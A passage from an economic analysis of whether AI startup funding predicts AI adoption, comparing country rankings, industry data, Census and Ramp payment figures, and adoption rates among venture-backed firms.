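| Singapore | $301 | 3 | 63.4% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Canada | $104 | 4 | 37.3% | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Belgium | $101 | 5 | 39.0% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Australia | $93 | 6 | 39.5% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Sweden | $92 | 7 | 36.1% | 9 | −2 | 4 |
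| United Kingdom | $85 | 8 | 42.2% | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| France | $64 | 9 | 47.8% | 2 | 7 | 49 |
| Germany | $47 | 10 | 31.1% | 11 | −1 | 1 |
| South Korea | $34 | 11 | 37.1% | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Japan | $9 | 12 | 22.5% | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 202, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 202) ÷ (12 × 143) = 1 − 1,212 ÷ 1,716 = 0.29

The correlation of 0.29 is weak and positive, but a sample of twelve countries is too small to establish that a relationship exists. If the two rankings were unrelated, ρ would still fall between about −0.59 and 0.59 in 95 percent of samples this size. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.35 to 0.75, so the data are compatible both with no relationship and with a fairly strong one.

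### How easily the result changes

Small changes in the method move ρ a long way.

| Version | Countries | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment in 2025, per head | 12 | 0.29 |
| The same, without the United States | 11 | 0.50 |
| The same, without Japan | 11 | 0.08 |
| The same, with China added | 13 | 0.45 |
| Private AI investment from 2013 to 2025, per head | 13 | 0.23 |
| Newly funded AI companies in 2025, per head | 13 | 0.49 |

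Adding up thirteen years of investment does not make it a better proxy for adoption. The number of companies seems to be a better proxy than the dollars invested. Among the ten countries for which Stanford HAI gives both 2025 figures, the correlation with adoption (ρ) is 0.60 for companies and 0.36 for dollars. This fits the earlier finding that a few giant rounds distort the totals, but ten countries are too few to be confident of the difference.

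China raises the correlation because it is low on both measures, with about $9 per head in funding and, in an earlier Microsoft estimate, 15.4 percent of people using AI. Its funding figure is doubtful, though. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than the $131.8 billion of private investment that Quid records there from 2013 to 2025.

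The choice of database matters more for single countries than for the world total. Quid puts British AI investment in 2025 at 5.9 billion dollars, while the OECD puts it at 13.8 billion. Three British deals in the OECD's data add up to 6.7 billion, more than Quid's total. With the OECD's figure, the United Kingdom would move from eighth to fourth in funding per head, and ρ would rise to 0.38.

AI use also changes quickly. By the second quarter of 2026, France had reached 49.6 percent and fourth place in the world, according to *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l'IA* (Rakt, 2026). South Korea had climbed from 16th to 12th, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). If the other eleven countries in the table kept their order, South Korea's rise alone would lower ρ to 0.14.

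South Korea's rise also suggests that the relationship is so weak because funding recorded in one country can raise adoption in another. The share of Koreans using generative AI grew by 43 percent between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Microsoft credits better support for Asian languages, and notes that ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. OpenAI's investors helped pay for that improvement, and databases count their money as US funding.

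### Whether funding adds anything to income

Richer countries tend to use more AI and attract more AI startup funding. A proxy for adoption should therefore do more than separate rich countries from poor ones, because income figures already do that and are available for almost every country.

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, tested how well the mix of jobs in a country predicts its use of AI. They took exposure scores for occupations from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, which are based on workers' and experts' judgements of which tasks AI could automate. They then averaged the scores for each of 141 countries:

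national exposure = Σ (c × e) ÷ Σ c

Here c is the number of people in an occupation and e is the occupation's exposure. The scores run from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large finance industry. The share of white-collar workers alone accounts for 91 percent of the variation between countries.

Murugan and colleagues compared exposure with three measures of use: Claude usage per 100,000 working-age people, from the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's regular publication on how people use its models; OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT messages per person; and Microsoft's estimates. The table gives R², the share of the variation between countries that each set of predictors accounts for.

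| Measure of use | Countries | Income alone | Exposure alone | Income and white-collar share | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 114 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 88 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Generative AI (Microsoft) | 106 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Exposure looks like a good predictor of adoption on its own, but it adds almost nothing once income and the share of white-collar workers are known. Murugan and colleagues did not include funding among their predictors. Funding would have the same problem, probably a worse one, because most countries in their sample attract so little venture money that funding can hardly distinguish between them.

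The twelve countries allow a rough check. GDP per head in 2024 has a rank correlation of only about 0.20 with use in these countries, since they are all fairly rich, and about 0.70 with funding. A partial correlation estimates how closely funding (F) and use (U) agree after allowing for income (I):

partial ρ = (ρFU − ρFI × ρUI) ÷ √((1 − ρFI²) × (1 − ρUI²))

= (0.29 − 0.70 × 0.20) ÷ √(0.51 × 0.96) = 0.21

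So funding may contain a little information that income lacks, but with twelve countries a value of 0.21 is indistinguishable from zero.

Funding does not help explain AI use in the United Arab Emirates, the most striking case where income and jobs predict it poorly. In the fitted relationship, each extra 0.10 of exposure goes with about 20 more percentage points of people using AI. The Emirates score 0.281 and the United States 0.323, so use in the Emirates should be about 9 points lower, but it is 39 points higher. Funding also wrongly suggests lower use in the Emirates, where AI companies raised about $390 per head between 2013 and 2025, compared with about $2,200 in the United States.

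### The seller's industry and the buyer's

Transport ranked first among industries by AI funding for most of the past decade. AI companies in mobility and autonomous vehicles raised 147.4 billion dollars between 2012 and 2022, and companies in the United States and China received 94 percent of it. But information and finance use AI the most, according to the Census Bureau's survey.

Funding for self-driving vehicles paid for many years of research before there was much to sell. Even successful companies add few adopters, because a driverless taxi operator counts as one firm using AI, however many cars it has, and its passengers don't count. The survey would show wider use only if such companies sold their systems to hauliers, bus operators and delivery firms.

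IT infrastructure and hosting now receives the most AI startup funding, 109.3 billion dollars in 2025. The information industry also has the highest reported rate of AI use of any broad US industry, at 45 percent of firms in late March 2026. This closer match between funding and adoption is partly superficial, because the OECD's funding category includes model developers, whose customers are in every industry.

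To get from the seller's industry, which funding databases record, to the buyer's, which surveys record, a researcher would need to know where each group of startups sells:

money behind AI used in industry j = Σ (money raised by startups in industry i × share of their sales that goes to industry j)

The sum runs over all industries i that contain AI startups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI startups in software raise 90 million dollars and those in health care raise 10 million. The software startups make 20 percent of their sales to other software firms, 50 percent to finance and 30 percent to health care. The health startups sell only to health care.

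| Industry | Raised by AI startups in the industry | Money behind AI sold to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Software | $90 million | $18 million |
| Finance | $0 | $45 million |
| Health care | $10 million | $37 million |

The industry ranking reverses almost completely, with software dropping from first to last and finance rising from last to first, even though finance contains no AI startups. Funding databases don't record the shares of sales, and most private companies don't publish them.

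Industry labels should mislead less where startups sell mainly to firms in the same industry. Health care may be one example, since many medical AI companies sell to hospitals and clinics. AI companies in health care, drugs and biotechnology raised 20 billion dollars in 2025, about 8 percent of the total, and health care's adoption rate at year-end was slightly above the national average. But the category also includes companies that use AI to develop their own drugs, and one case of rough agreement is weak evidence.

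Funding totals by country also don't show where AI companies' customers are, whether the OECD sorts deals by the company's country or the investor's. The two methods rank countries differently. In 2025, British investors supplied 20.7 billion dollars to AI companies worldwide, one and a half times what British AI companies raised.

### The San Francisco Bay Area

Within the United States, AI funding is concentrated in one region. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, raised 152 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026, or 57 percent of all the venture money PitchBook counted in the country.

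Most US firms that use AI must be outside the Bay Area, which has a little over 2 percent of the country's population and probably a similar share of its firms. In the same quarter, 19.1 percent of US firms used AI, so even if every Bay Area firm had used it, they would have made up only about an eighth of adopters.

The region may still have the highest adoption rate, because it has so many software companies and jobs that suit AI. If so, funding would identify the leader correctly. It would be much less useful for ranking the other states, where a single large round can change a state's position for a year. If OpenAI had moved its headquarters to Ohio before its latest round, Ohio would have led the country in AI funding that quarter, even if no other firm there used AI more.

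Funding is also less necessary as a proxy when comparing states, because the Census Bureau samples firms by state and asks them all the same question. Its estimates for small states are less precise than the national estimate, but they at least measure AI use.

### A proxy that researchers did check

An indirect measure can rank industries well. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (November 2026), a team mostly from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University used annual reports filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission to score large listed companies on how far they had adopted AI. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements in these reports, which gives some protection against hype.

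The team first searched each report for paragraphs that mention AI, then had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini score the company from 1 to 5 and checked the results by hand. A 1 means no sign that the company uses AI, a 3 means AI is part of particular products or processes, and a 5 means AI is central to the company's strategy and finances. In 2024 the insurer Everest scored 1 because it mentioned AI only as a source of new regulation. FedEx scored 4 for using AI to improve its operations and testing AI-guided robots that sort packages, and Meta scored 5.

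The scores, averaged by industry, had a correlation of 0.76 with the Census Bureau's adoption rates for 2023 and 2024. Their correlation with the Ramp AI Index was 0.72 in 2023, 0.82 in 2024 and 0.87 in 2025. The Census Bureau's rates come from a survey and Ramp's from payment records, so agreement with both is much better evidence than agreement with one.

If the comparison covered about 19 broad industries, the confidence interval around the 0.76 correlation would run from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The information industry is far ahead on both measures, so it may account for much of the correlation. The scores are also a poor guide to the level of adoption. In 2025, 21 percent of the companies scored 4 or 5, while 35.3 percent of US firms with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau in late March 2026 that they used AI. The two figures differ partly because a high score requires much more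 than occasional use.

Annual reports are probably a better measure of AI adoption than funding because they describe how a company uses AI in its own business. A bank's use of AI counts under banking, whoever made the software, whereas funding records describe the company that made it.

The team also compared the scores with each company's capital spending as a share of revenue and found no clear relationship. They suggest that most firms use AI through cloud services instead of building their own infrastructure. If so, even a firm's own capital spending is a poor measure of how much AI it uses.

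## Whether venture-backed firms use AI more than others

Startups buy AI as well as sell it, and surveys and payment records include them alongside other firms. These data show that venture-backed firms use AI much more often than firms without venture funding. This is the strongest firm-level evidence that funding and adoption are correlated.

### Startups in 2017

The best early evidence comes from *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023), which uses the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey. The bureau sent the survey to 850,000 firms in 2018, and 69 percent answered. It covered 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The paper counts a firm as an AI user if it produced goods or services with at least one of five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition or automated guided vehicles. By that definition, 5.8 percent of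 firms used AI, or 18.2 percent when weighted by employment.

The definition includes some fairly ordinary software. Outside manufacturing, medical laboratories had the highest rate, 23.7 percent, followed by doctors' offices at 19.0 percent. Most of the users in both groups had voice recognition, presumably for dictating notes.

The survey also recorded the owners, finances and strategies of about 75,000 startups no more than five years old. Only 0.9 percent had venture capital among their starting funds. Of these venture-backed startups, 18.8 percent used AI, compared with 5.9 percent of the others.

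Part of that 12.9-point gap reflects the kind of company that venture firms choose. McElheran and colleagues therefore compared startups in the same state and narrowly defined industry, with similar age, early growth and starting capital. Among these, venture-backed startups were 10.7 percentage points more likely to use AI. Controlling also for the owner's education and motives, city size, patents, recent innovations and business strategy reduced the estimate to 8.6 points, or two thirds of the raw gap, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5.6 to 11.7. In a larger sample that included firms up to about 20 years old, the estimate was 5.8 points.

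Startups with venture funding were much more likely to use AI, but 97 percent of the startups using AI had no venture funding, so looking only at funded startups would miss almost all of the users.

The geographic pattern of startups' AI use did not match that of venture capital very well either. The table shows some of the 49 metropolitan areas with more than a million people, ranked by the share of single-site startups using AI. The last column ranks them by the share of those startups' workers who were at AI-using firms.

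| Metropolitan area | Startups using AI | Rank | Rank by employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco–Oakland | 9.5% | 1 | 2 |
| Nashville | 8.3% | 2 | 8 |
| San Antonio | 8.3% | 2 | 38 |
| Las Vegas | 7.7% | 4 | 43 |
| San Jose | 7.1% | 8 | 6 |
| Boston | 6.7% | 13 | 19 |
| Riverside, California | 5.9% | 21 | 1 |
| New York | 5.5% | 32 | 13 |

San Francisco ranks first, but New York and Boston, two of the largest centres of American venture capital, both rank below Las Vegas. Some of this is noise, because the ranking covers roughly 30,000 startups, or about 600 per area, which makes a rate of 6 percent uncertain by about two points either way. Venture-backed firms are also too rare to change a city's figure much. Even if one startup in twenty had venture money, the 13-point higher rate of AI use among those firms would add only about 0.6 points to the local rate.

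### Ramp's customers in 2026

The gap is much wider in recent payment records. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (April 2026) splits Ramp's customers by who funds them. Accordion, a consultancy that advises companies owned by private equity firms, reproduces an earlier version of this split in *AI in PE*. Private equity firms mostly buy established companies.

| Customers paying for AI | 2025 | March 2026 |
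|---|---|---|
| Venture-backed | 77.4% | 80% |
| Backed by private equity | 58.8% | 64% |
| All others | 40.8% | 45% |
| All customers | not compared | 50.4% |

Venture-backed firms were more likely than others to pay for AI in every industry that Ramp tracks, including construction, where 77 percent of them did, and food, where 67 percent did. Ramp calls the source of funding the strongest single predictor of AI adoption in its data, but this is hard to check because Ramp did not publish a model that compares predictors. The spread in adoption between industries was 47 points in September, wider than the 35-point gap between venture-backed and other firms.

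The industry comparison may also be less reliable than it looks. Ramp's software assigns each customer to an industry, and a venture-backed company classified as construction may well be a startup that makes scheduling software for builders.

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked Ramp payments to employment records for 21,559 firms. Two of its authors are Ramp researchers, and the third is the chief economist of Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. The paper uses a stricter definition of adoption, counting a firm only once it had spent at least 100 dollars on AI in each of three consecutive months. Venture-backed firms made up 34.0 percent of the 5,633 adopters and 9.5 percent of the 15,926 firms that never adopted. Those shares imply that about 56 percent of the venture-backed firms adopted, compared with about 21 percent of the rest, which is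 again a gap of 35 points. Both sets of figures describe Ramp's customers, though, so their agreement shows only that the gap doesn't depend on counting one-off purchases.

### Selection or pressure from investors

Ramp offers two explanations for the gap. One is that venture firms choose founders who would have used AI anyway, and few would now back a founder who didn't. The other is that investors push the companies they fund to use AI, through directives, discounts negotiated for the whole portfolio and a general expectation that everyone uses the latest tools. McElheran and colleagues had raised both possibilities for the 2017 data but could not separate their effects.

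A third explanation is that many venture-backed companies need AI as an input to their products. A startup that sells a legal assistant built on someone else's model has to pay for that model every month. Investors now put most of their money into AI companies, so this probably explains a large part of the 2026 gap. It could also explain why the gap exists in every industry.

The evidence leans towards selection, though none of it is decisive. Private equity firms usually own a controlling share of their companies and can give orders, while venture firms usually hold a minority. If investors' orders were the main cause, companies owned by private equity should be at least as far ahead in AI use as venture-backed ones, but their lead is much smaller. Ramp attributes this to private equity firms knowing less about technology. But Accordion found that 98 percent of private equity investors had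 told their companies' finance chiefs to make AI a priority, and that fewer than a third of the finance chiefs had done so in a meaningful way. Accordion sells help with this problem, so the second figure may be too low.

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, tested the influence of investors more directly, but they looked at staffing. They followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021 and found that those whose work was most exposed to generative AI cut staff after ChatGPT's release. If venture investors were pressing companies to use AI, the cuts should have been different in venture-backed startups, but the study found no conclusive sign of a difference. The cuts were largest where the founder could code or had studied computer science, which suggests that the founder's skills mattered more than the investor's advice. Job cuts are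 an incomplete measure of AI use, however, because a startup can use a lot of AI without cutting any jobs.

Some investors are trying to spread AI. Ramp's *The "AI evangelist" exponent* describes a company that Anthropic launched with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to install Claude at midsize businesses. The company launched after March, so it can't explain the March figures, but later data may show its effect.

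To separate selection from pressure, researchers would need to follow the same firms before and after their first venture round. Ramp knows when each customer first paid for AI, and funding databases record when each round closed. A fair comparison group would be firms that raise their first round a year later, since venture firms found those attractive too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of newly funded firms paid for AI just before their round and 80 percent six months after it. Over the same months, the share among firms that had yet to raise money went from 66 to 71 percent. Then

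effect of the funding = (80 − 70) − (71 − 66) = 5 points

In that case only 5 points of the 35-point gap would come from what happened after the investment, and those 5 points would combine the investors' influence with the effect of having more cash. Portfolio discounts would give a clearer test of the investors' influence. If a venture firm negotiates a discount with one AI vendor, its companies should switch to that vendor soon afterwards, and similar startups with other investors should not.

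Kharazian and colleagues studied the effect of AI on hiring by comparing adopters with firms that adopted later, because firms that never adopted were too different. Before adopting, the median adopter was growing its staff by 6.0 percent a year, compared with 1.6 percent at firms that never adopted.

### How far venture-backed firms can move the adoption rate

Ramp does not say in its April article how many of its customers are venture-backed, but the published rates set a limit. Let v be the share of customers with venture backing and p the share backed by private equity. The overall rate is the average of the three groups' rates, weighted by their size:

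50.4 = 80v + 64p + 45(1 − v − p)

which simplifies to

5.4 = 35v + 19p

If no customer had private equity backing, the venture-backed share v would be 5.4 ÷ 35, or about 15 percent. Any private equity share above zero lowers v, so v is at most about 15 percent, give or take a point or two for rounding. If 10 percent of customers had private equity backing, v would be 10 percent. The linked sample of 21,559 firms is consistent with this, since about 16 percent were venture-backed. That sample leaves out firms with fewer than five workers or little spending on Ramp, so it may not match the index exactly.

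Venture-backed firms are far rarer in the economy as a whole. They were 0.9 percent of the young firms that McElheran and colleagues studied, and Janeway and colleagues cite a figure below 0.5 percent for all firms founded each year. If at least 10 percent of Ramp's customers are venture-backed, that share is at least ten times the national one.

Venture-backed companies make up 0.9 percent of firms and have a 35-point advantage in AI use, so they add about 0.3 points to the national adoption rate. Even if all of them went from not using AI to using it, the rate would rise by only 0.9 points. The Census Bureau's rate rose 7.7 points in the year to November 2026, so almost all of that rise must have come from firms that never had venture funding. Funding can therefore be strongly linked to AI use in individual firms even though funded firms have almost no direct effect on the national rate.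 Funded firms would have more influence on a rate weighted by employment, because some grow very large.

Customers with venture or private equity backing account for only about a sixth of the 31-point gap between Ramp's AI adoption rate and the Census rate. Removing them lowers Ramp's rate from 50.4 to 45 percent, when the Census rate was 19.1 percent.

### Startups as one another's customers

Venture-backed firms matter far more for spending on AI than for the number of firms using it. According to Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026), the median venture-backed company that paid for AI in July spent $76.29 per employee. The median was $7.38 for companies backed by private equity and $8.00 for the rest. Small firms generally spend more per employee, but the median for all small firms was only $22.79, so size does not fully explain the difference.

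AI companies seldom publish how much of their revenue comes from other startups. A rough illustration for 1,000 Ramp customers uses Ramp's medians and the mix of 10 percent venture-backed and 10 percent private equity that reproduces the 50.4 percent rate. It assumes that every firm has the same number of employees and spends the median for its group.

| Group | Firms | Firms paying for AI | Monthly spending per employee | Share of all AI spending |
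|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture-backed | 100 | 80 | $76.29 | 65% |
| Backed by private equity | 100 | 64 | $7.38 | 5% |
| All others | 800 | 360 | $8.00 | 30% |

Venture-backed firms are 16 percent of the paying firms here and provide nearly two thirds of the money. If they had half as many employees per firm as the others, they would still provide almost half. Their share in the whole economy must be much lower, because such firms are much rarer outside Ramp. These estimates also rely on medians, which don't reflect how much the heaviest spenders in each group spend.

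Venture-backed startups' spending on AI can raise AI companies' revenue without any new adopters. A startup that raises 10 million dollars and spends 1 million of it on model access adds 1 million to a model developer's sales, but at most one firm to the adoption count. The higher sales may then help the developer raise its own next round. Some revenue is also counted twice. If a law firm pays a startup 100 dollars for an AI tool, and the startup pays 60 of those dollars to OpenAI, the two companies together report 160 dollars of revenue from the law firm's 100 dollars.

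Buying from several developers has a similar effect, because a firm that pays two developers counts as two customers but only one adopter. In March, 35.2 percent of Ramp's customers paid OpenAI and 30.6 percent paid Anthropic. These shares add up to 65.8 percent, but only 50.4 percent paid for any AI, so at least 15.4 percent, or about three in ten of the paying firms, must have paid both. Among venture-backed customers, 66 percent paid Anthropic and 59 percent paid OpenAI, and at least 45 percent paid both, which is more than half of those paying for AI.

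A fall in venture funding could therefore hurt AI companies' sales long before it showed in the adoption rate, because startups would run short of money to spend on one another's products.

### Whether other firms follow within months

Ramp claims that the broader market does what early adopters do "a few months later". If so, venture-backed firms would be a useful early signal of what other firms will do, even though there are so few of them.

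The claim is based on a prediction about AI vendors. In March, OpenAI led Anthropic among all customers, but Anthropic led among venture-backed firms and in the three industries that use AI most. Ramp predicted that other customers would follow, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April. Anthropic still led in September, 43.8 percent to 40.6 percent.

That success is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI's lead shrank from 11 points in February to 4.6 in March, so anyone extending that trend by a month would have made the same forecast without knowing who funded whom. In June, Ramp also changed how it tracks vendors, so the older figures are hard to compare with the newer ones.

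Switching between two chatbots is much easier than starting to use AI, and the lag in adoption looks more like years. Between Ramp's two breakdowns, adoption among firms without institutional investors rose only from 40.8 to 45 percent. Even at the whole index's faster pace of about 12 points a year, these firms would need almost three years from March to reach the 80 percent that venture-backed firms had already reached.

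Comparing rates over a longer period gives a longer lag. In 2017, 18.8 percent of venture-backed startups used AI, while the national rate in the Census Bureau's survey did not reach 19 percent until early 2026. The technologies and the survey questions changed completely in between, so these figures don't establish a lag of eight years, but they fit poorly with a lag of only a few months.

Some groups catch up quickly. Accordion's figures from Ramp show that adoption among manufacturers backed by private equity rose from 27 to 52 percent in a year. But the gap will narrow eventually even if the slower groups aren't following the faster ones, because a group at 80 percent has little room left to grow.

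Ramp's index can now be filtered by funding background, so it could be used to test whether other firms follow venture-backed firms with a constant lag. If they do, their adoption curve should look like the venture-backed curve shifted later by the same number of months in both 2024 and 2026. The pause in adoption in late 2025 would be especially informative, since venture-backed firms should have paused first.
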